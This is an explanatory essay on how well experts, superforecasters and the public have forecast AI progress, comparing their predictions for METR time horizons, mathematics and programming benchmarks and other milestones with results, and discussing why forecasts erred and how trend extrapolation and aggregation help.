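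We can also calculate the doubling time each group's answer implies by dividing the time it allows by 2.415, the number of doublings needed. The experts' answer of 2030 could mean any day of that year, from 1,352 to 1,716 days after the survey opened, so it implies a doubling time of 560 to 711 days.

| Source of forecast | Date | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's rate since 2023 | March 2027 | 4.3 months |
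| METR's rate since 2019 | August 2027 | 6.4 months |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 8 to 13 months |
| Experts | 2030 | 18 to 23 months |
| Public | 2037 | 53 to 58 months |

All three groups expected slower growth than METR had measured over any period of several years. The experts' expected doubling time was about three times as long as the longer of METR's two doubling times, and the public's was more than eight times as long.

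Exponential growth bias cannot explain why the public expects an eight-hour horizon only in 2037. The public's median forecast for the longest 80% horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026 was 3 hours, a gain of 1.5 hours in just over eight months. If the horizon kept growing by the same number of hours per month, without compounding, it would reach eight hours in spring 2029. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach eight hours by the end of 2027. The public's forecasts therefore imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026, with five more hours taking at least ten years.

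The experts' two answers have the same problem to a lesser degree. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a straight line from there reaches eight hours in September 2028. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours, and their date of 2028 for reaching eight hours fits a straight line.

Some caution about the date was reasonable. An 80% horizon of eight hours would probably mean a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure that spring. METR also warns that it may measure a new model late or not at all. A careful forecaster might have added a year for these problems, and others may have expected a shortage of chips, money or training data. But it is hard to think of a reason to expect three hours this year and eight hours only in 2037. Many members of the public may have answered the two questions separately, and guessed about ten years for the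 second because it sounded difficult.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 and close to the other two groups' medians.

METR's November update put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. If that refers to 50% success, the usual four- to sixfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours. The gap may be wider for recent models. In April, the best 80% horizon was an eighth of the 12 hours that METR had measured for Opus 4.6 at 50% success. An eightfold gap would now imply five hours. Even that is well above all three groups' forecasts for the year, and AI may already have reached the eight-hour milestone.

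The forecasts for programming benchmarks were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) reached the experts' median forecast for 2030 soon after they made it. Scores on FrontierMath have almost certainly passed the forecasts too. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, and a system that can solve those problems should solve far more than 75% of the easier ones. The public's forecast of 50% was further off than the experts' forecast.

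The hardest milestone was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven important problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted between 18 August and 15 September that year, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving another.

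The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The other two groups gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts said 3% or less for 2027, and about a tenth said 45% or more.

It took about a year. Williams reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge began the search in an easier area of mathematics, then steered it towards another in which it seemed possible to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

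On the plain wording of the question, AI has clearly done what the panel was asked about. A forecast of 10% by 2027 would therefore get a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But panellists had read the terms differently. One noted that AI's contribution had to be something "likely not producible without AI". Others assumed that the Clay Institute would have to award the prize, which it does only after a solution has been in print for at least two years. If so, the 2027 forecasts could still score well, because two years from September 2026 is September 2028. Alpöge had also released computer code without a conventional paper. The plain reading is still the better test, since a forecast that failed only because the prize committee was slow would not be evidence about AI.

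Many of the panellists who gave high probabilities relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Sceptics dismissed this as corporate promotion, or quoted the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from producing anything serious about the problems. OpenAI's solution came about two months after Hassabis's deadline. One mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques but did not seem capable of the creative work required. Another expert thought the Riemann hypothesis was especially well suited to joint work by people and computers, and compared it with the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps that mathematicians proved with extensive computer checking.

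The sceptical mathematician may have described the AI of 2025 accurately and been wrong only about how fast it would improve. Sceptics also correctly pointed out that the best AI solved under 10% of FrontierMath Tier 4, but within 15 months the best AI solved at least 10%.

### A question about votes

In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is widely useful but does not transform society.

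Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out two problems with this: panellists had been asked which scenario would match reality best, and no option was slower than "slow". Someone who expected AI to stagnate completely would still have had to choose "slow", so choosing it did not mean expecting everything in its description.

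The more serious mistake was reading the answers as probabilities. The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for "rapid", even while thinking it has no chance of being the majority view. One of the panel's forecasters later admitted misreading the question.

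According to the Institute's corrected report, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The public's average was 26%, making this one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts. The difference is statistically significant but may mean little. If three in ten members of the public had no idea how the panel would vote and put a third on each option, while the rest answered like the experts, the public's average would be about 26%.

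The Institute also discarded a question about AI in schools because so many people misunderstood it. Panellists saw a starting value of 2% of work hours, which came from an early draft of a study. The later version put the figure at about 4%, and both groups might have answered higher if they had seen it. The company that supplied the superforecasters complained in *Good Judgment's What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's summary of the fifth wave left out important nuance from the full report.

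Murphy and colleagues also checked whether careless answers explain why the public expects less progress. They took 832 members of the public who had answered 24 short-term forecasting questions in an earlier study, such as Meta's share price at the end of May 2025, and split them into a more accurate and a less accurate group. If carelessness explained the gap, the more accurate group's forecasts should have been closer to the experts'. Instead, the two groups did not differ significantly on half of the 68 forecasts, and the more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. This is good evidence against carelessness, but it does not rule out ignorance of AI, since someone who has never heard of FrontierMath can still forecast share prices sensibly.

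### Why the order of the groups reverses

The public's early dates for human-level AI are inconsistent with its late dates for measurable milestones. Anyone who expects AGI within two years, as the median participant in the 2023 AIMS survey did, should also expect AI to be able to complete an eight-hour programming task by then.

The simplest explanation is that the surveys asked different people. LEAP's public has practice at forecasting, while other surveys questioned readers of newspaper-style publications or a cross-section of adults. The experts differ too, since those who gave dates around 2060 answered before ChatGPT was released. But LEAP's experts still put AGI at 2050, so they do not expect every milestone soon. The dates LEAP's own public expects for AGI would provide a direct test, but the Institute's published highlights from the eighth wave give AGI dates only for the experts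 and superforecasters.

Precise definitions explain only part of the reversal. An 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks is less open to interpretation than "AGI", but Walsh's readers and the Americans surveyed in 2018 also had definitions, and they still gave early dates.

The starting values probably matter more. Someone who thinks AI is already nearly as capable as a person will expect human-level AI soon. Telling them that the best AI reliably manages only 1.5 hours of work corrects that view, but they still have to judge how fast AI is improving. An expert is more likely to know how quickly the figure has been rising, while someone who doesn't know may forecast a value close to the one they were shown. The Millennium Prize question fits this explanation. Everyone was told that only one problem had been solved in 25 years, so the experts had no rising trend to extend, and the groups agreed.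 The question about AI's effect on society fits less well, because it gave no starting value that could have kept the public's forecasts low, yet the public still expected less than the experts.

The type of question may also affect how unsure people guess. When asked how likely human-level AI is, they have no figure to start from and may just say 50%, as some people seem to have done in 2018. If the question is about a benchmark score, they can stay close to the current one. The same uncertainty would then look like optimism in the first survey and pessimism in the second.

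The experts' combination of answers is easier to defend, because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far off if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI names this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expected it to take several decades. Still, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later.

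None of these surveys varied one feature at a time, so we cannot say how much each explanation contributes. The Institute could find out fairly cheaply by randomly splitting its public panel into three groups and asking each for an AGI date. One group would see no figures, another the current time horizon, and the third both the horizon and its doubling time. If seeing the starting value makes people expect slower progress, the group shown only the horizon should give later dates than the group shown no figures, and adding the doubling time should bring the dates forward again.

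## Scored forecasts: who was right about the pace

Most of the forecasts in the last two sections are about dates still to come, so nobody can score them yet. But hundreds of other predictions about AI have come due. The largest test to include experts, superforecasters and the public is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

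### The 2022 tournament

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and those whose explanations their teammates found most useful won cash prizes. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four results in AI.

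| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off every time. On the olympiad question, the experts' probability gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' gets 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

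These four errors look more like a single mistake. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been one in 500 by the experts' figures and about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so anyone who failed to expect it was likely to get all four questions wrong.

Experts were ahead on AI, but across the whole tournament, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts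 $3.50.

The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI specialists' success may have come partly from enthusiasm for their own subject. The tournament also had few AI specialists, and only nine answered its question about when advanced AI would arrive.

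Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, had thought the experts might do better on AI because the field was moving so quickly. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he also said he expected that both groups had underestimated the cost of the largest AI training run, the superforecasters by more. The experts had forecast about $65 million.

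Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's views about the risks humanity faces by 2100, and it may not indicate who is right about the longer-term future of AI. A better test will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Why the public's low score says little about AI

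Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, at about the 3rd percentile. They were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. They answered some of the tournament's questions in a separate survey, which did not ask for their reasons.

Their score does not show who is better at forecasting AI, because it combines all the subjects they answered questions about. A person can be bad at predicting the price of hydrogen and still be good at predicting what chatbots will be able to do. The Institute also reports no public forecast for any of the four AI results above.

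Some of the public's other answers suggest that many people had not thought the questions through. Their median date for human extinction was 2500, but their median forecast for the number of people still to be born was 9 billion. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in about 70 years. People who gave inconsistent dates for AGI and human-level AI in other surveys may not have thought those questions through either.

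Even the participants who beat the public did no better individually than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's success on these questions therefore does not show that it works for AI, where it would have predicted that the MATH score would stay at its 2022 level.

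### Contests on benchmark scores

A year before the tournament, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned a contest on AI benchmarks. In August 2021, 60 to 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. The first results came the following summer.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
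|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected the MATH score to reach 52% in 2025, but it nearly reached that level three years early. On the altered images, which test reliability more than raw ability, AI did slightly worse than they expected.

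The MATH result came out on the last day that counted for the 2022 forecast. If the developers had published it a day later, that forecast would have looked much better, but the forecasters' 21% prediction for 2023 would have been almost as wrong as their 2022 prediction actually was.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. They gave it about a 25% chance of exceeding the score AI reached in 2022. Steinhardt himself had thought that even Hypermind's forecasts predicted too much progress, and he suspected that most AI researchers would have predicted less than he did.

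In hindsight, the forecasters had good reason to give a wider range. The starting score of 6.9% came from the first few attempts, when developers had hardly begun to work on the benchmark. First scores on a new benchmark may reflect this lack of effort more than the difficulty of the questions. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, AI scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the contests of 2021 to 2023 as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated benchmark progress. It recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, with a separate record for each type of forecaster.

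A larger tournament on the website Metaculus gave a more mixed result. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. For each one, he checked where the true value fell within the combined forecast's range of outcomes. The true values should be spread evenly across that range if the forecasts are unbiased, and cluster near the top if forecasters expected too little.

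The 69 questions taken together showed no evidence of bias in either direction, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. Their overestimates were usually large.

Prieto saw problems with concluding that AI does better in tests than in the world. One of the computing questions was about a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends on conference deadlines, so both provide little evidence about AI's usefulness.

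The forecasts were also not very good, despite prize money. Under Metaculus's scoring rule, spreading probability evenly over all the allowed answers scores zero. The combined forecasts averaged 0.7, compared with 2.2 for similar questions across the whole site. About 30% of the combined forecasts scored below zero.

### Essays, laundry and driverless cars

In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers also forecast when AI would reach specific milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, the researchers' median forecast for when AI would write a good high-school essay was 2026. Chatbots could do it by early 2023. The researchers expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050. In late 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which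 the top student had scored 90.

Researchers in later surveys made similar errors over much shorter periods. 80,000 Hours pointed out in its review of AGI forecasts that researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python programs until around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already.

The 2016 respondents overestimated progress on physical tasks. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could. These examples are not a fair sample of the milestones, and a median date should be too early about half the time. Still, missing the Putnam date by a quarter of a century is hard to attribute to chance.

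Self-driving cars are the best-known case of people expecting too much. In 2016, John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Nine years later, the LEAP panel's starting figure for the autonomous share of all American ride-hailing trips was 0.27%. Zimmer had an interest in attracting investors, but Stuart Russell, who wasn't selling self-driving cars, also gave a much earlier date than Meikle's participants, whose forecasts look more accurate so far.

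Part of the explanation may be that driving requires much higher reliability than a mathematics benchmark. Solving 98% of a set of mathematics problems is an excellent result, but a car that crashed on 2% of its trips would be far too dangerous, and lowering that rate to an acceptable level could take many more years than getting it down to 2% did. Companies also need permits, vehicles and insurance before they can replace drivers, none of which a benchmark requires.

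### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasts for 2025 were much closer than those in Steinhardt's contest. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The last column below shows the gain they expected as a percentage of the gain that occurred, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

| Benchmark | Score near the start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the gain expected |
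|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

For comparison, the Hypermind forecasters had expected 13% of the gain on MATH in their first year.

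On Cybench, some forecasters judged the tasks hard without checking how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish results suggesting their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to rise quickly through the steep part of the curve to around 90%. Epoch AI agrees with most of their reasons and is unsure why scores stopped short of that.

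The forecasters did less well on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone by.

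The revenue result is some evidence against the theory that AI improves in tests but not in usefulness. The forecasters were among the people most enthusiastic about AI, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. They still underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

### Whether the error has shrunk

We cannot conclude from the 2025 results that forecasters in general have improved. Respondents found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and 73% said they had some experience in AI, so they were probably following progress more closely than the typical researcher or superforecaster. They also had some luck with the timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers later updated the starting figures to include it. The question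 would have been much harder to answer a month earlier.

Broader panels have continued to underestimate AI progress. The forecasts of LEAP's experts were already far too low on programming benchmarks in late 2025 and on time horizons in spring 2026. But panelists disagreed considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert expected 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. Some panelists may have been forecasting AI well all along, but identifying them requires scoring their forecasts repeatedly.

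Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 participants in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR's long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up recently, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Within weeks she decided her forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours, partly because of Opus 4.6's results on the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. It had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, closer to her first forecast than to her second, so even a strong forecaster can overreact to one striking result.

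Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026, with no need for people. Some forecasters who were usually bolder than her told her that this seemed high, but in February she again thought it was about right. With less than four weeks of the year left, people still direct much of the work at the leading companies, so her forecast looks sensible, though the event did not happen.

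The error has therefore shrunk among people who follow AI closely and extrapolate its trends. The evidence for everyone else is much weaker. No survey has asked the same people the same kind of question every year since 2021, so any apparent improvement could mean either that people got better at forecasting or that later surveys included better forecasters.

### Why expertise helps so little

Knowing how a technology works doesn't necessarily make a person good at forecasting it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who both studied AI risk, examined why predictions about AI had been so poor. They drew on work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who had compared professions in which experts perform well with professions in which they don't. Experts tend to do well when they:

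- soon find out whether they were right
- can split a problem into parts and work on each separately
- face similar problems again and again
- can check their judgment against objective measurements

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people who forecast human-level AI have poor conditions for developing skill. Weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 30 years may retire before anyone can check the prediction, and there will be only one such event to learn from.

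AI researchers learn quickly from their experiments which training methods work, but that may not help them predict how much the whole field will achieve in five years. Much of the progress on MATH came from larger models and better ways of using them, which a specialist in another part of AI could easily have missed.

Expertise is better suited to forecasting next year's benchmark scores. Results come in quickly, and a forecaster can estimate the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms separately. If experts have an advantage anywhere, it should be here, and the 2022 tournament suggests they had a modest one.

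The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist, found much the same in politics. Starting in the 1980s, he asked specialists to predict events over the next one to five years, inside and outside their own fields. In their own fields, they were barely more accurate than well-informed outsiders, and simple statistical rules beat both groups. Experts who explained everything with one big idea were less accurate than those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds.

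More recently, Tetlock and his colleagues scored expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear weapons. Some of the forecasts extended to 2022. *Long range subjective probability* reports that specialists did better than other experts on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to borders. Expertise can therefore help even over decades, but only in some subjects, and nobody yet knows whether AI is one of them.

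In a later tournament, 86 teams of social scientists predicted trends in American society, such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The more accurate teams tended to use simpler models and rely on past data.

### Why combining forecasts works

In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with a typical individual. The reason is easiest to see with an average. For any set of forecasts,

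(average forecast − truth)² = average of (each forecast − truth)² − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people predict benchmark scores of 20%, 30% and 70%, and the result is 45%. Their squared errors are 625, 225 and 625, an average of about 492. The average forecast, 40%, has a squared error of only 25, because the guess that was too high offset the two that were too low. The difference between the two figures, about 467, is the variance of the forecasts. A median also lets high and low guesses offset each other, and one absurd answer can't move it far.

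Combining forecasts improves accuracy much less when everyone makes the same mistake. If the three had said 10, 12 and 14%, their average would have been wrong by 33 points, about as much as each forecast alone. This is roughly what happened with MATH in 2022. Shared errors may also explain why Prieto found that answers were no more accurate on questions with more forecasters. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of an average of 25 forecasts is 72% as large as one person's, and with 100 forecasts it is still 71%. If the errors were independent, the figures would be 20% and 10%.

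Most of the evidence for combining forecasts comes from world politics. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that forecasters were on the correct side of 50% on an average of 75% of days, compared with 47% by chance. The project's best method for combining forecasts was on the correct side 86.2% of the time over 200 questions, according to *Research summary prediction polling*. The two figures may cover slightly different questions.

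The public's forecasts are also accurate when combined. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, which compares people with language models on the same questions. One question, listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median public forecast once ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd because language models had overtaken it.

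That is a respectable record for people with no special training. It makes the 2022 public sample's poor score less damning, since that score compares the public with a panel of specialists and proven forecasters. But ForecastBench covers subjects that most people hear about in the news. People may share the same gaps in knowledge about AI, in which case combining their answers would help less.

### What a non-expert can do with a trend line

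In the 2022 tournament, extending a trend did as well as any of the participants' forecasts, including their combined ones. This takes a recent measurement, a doubling time and a few minutes of arithmetic, so a person with no technical knowledge can do it.

Extrapolating the trend would have worked fairly well for METR's time horizon. Someone who started from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and applied the seven-month doubling time METR had just published would have predicted about 225 minutes for late November. METR later put the horizon of Opus 4.5, released that month, at 320 minutes. The prediction would have been 30% too low, mainly because growth had sped up.

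Starting again from those 320 minutes, the same person could have predicted the horizon for November 2026 with any of METR's three doubling times. The slowest gives 19 hours, the middle one 37 and the fastest 92. METR then reported a horizon of around 40 hours. The middle rate came close, but nobody could have known in advance that it would, so an honest forecaster would have given the whole range from 19 to 92 hours. That range would still have been more useful than the LEAP public's expectation of slow growth into the late 2030s.

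Forecasters could not extrapolate a trend on MATH in 2021, however, because the benchmark had no useful history beyond a single score of 6.9%. Karger makes a related point in the 80,000 Hours interview. An exponential curve looks flat near its beginning, so forecasters who disagree about whether progress is exponential or flat may make nearly the same short-term predictions, and scoring those predictions cannot settle the disagreement.

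A forecast can also rely on both an outdated starting figure and an outdated growth rate. The AI Digest survey gave a combined revenue of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part was from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

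A benchmark's trend also runs out as scores near 100%, and the forecaster then has to switch to a harder test.

The time horizon could rise sharply without a matching jump in the ability of a single agent. Cotra suspects that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones. A program that would take one person a year might consist of many pieces that each take a few weeks, and a team could build them side by side. If AI agents could reliably do 80 hours of work and keep good records for one another, they might be able to handle projects of almost any length. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task takes a large human team instead of one person. If AI also begins to speed up its own development, as in a fast take-off, a trend line that fits the past ten years could be wrong within months.

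Most people care more about their own work than about any of these measures. An accountant who wants to know when AI could take over the monthly accounts can't get the answer from METR's chart, because it is based mostly on software tasks. The next best option is to save a few real jobs from the office, try each new model on them, and record how many it gets right. After a year or two, the accountant would have a trend to extend.
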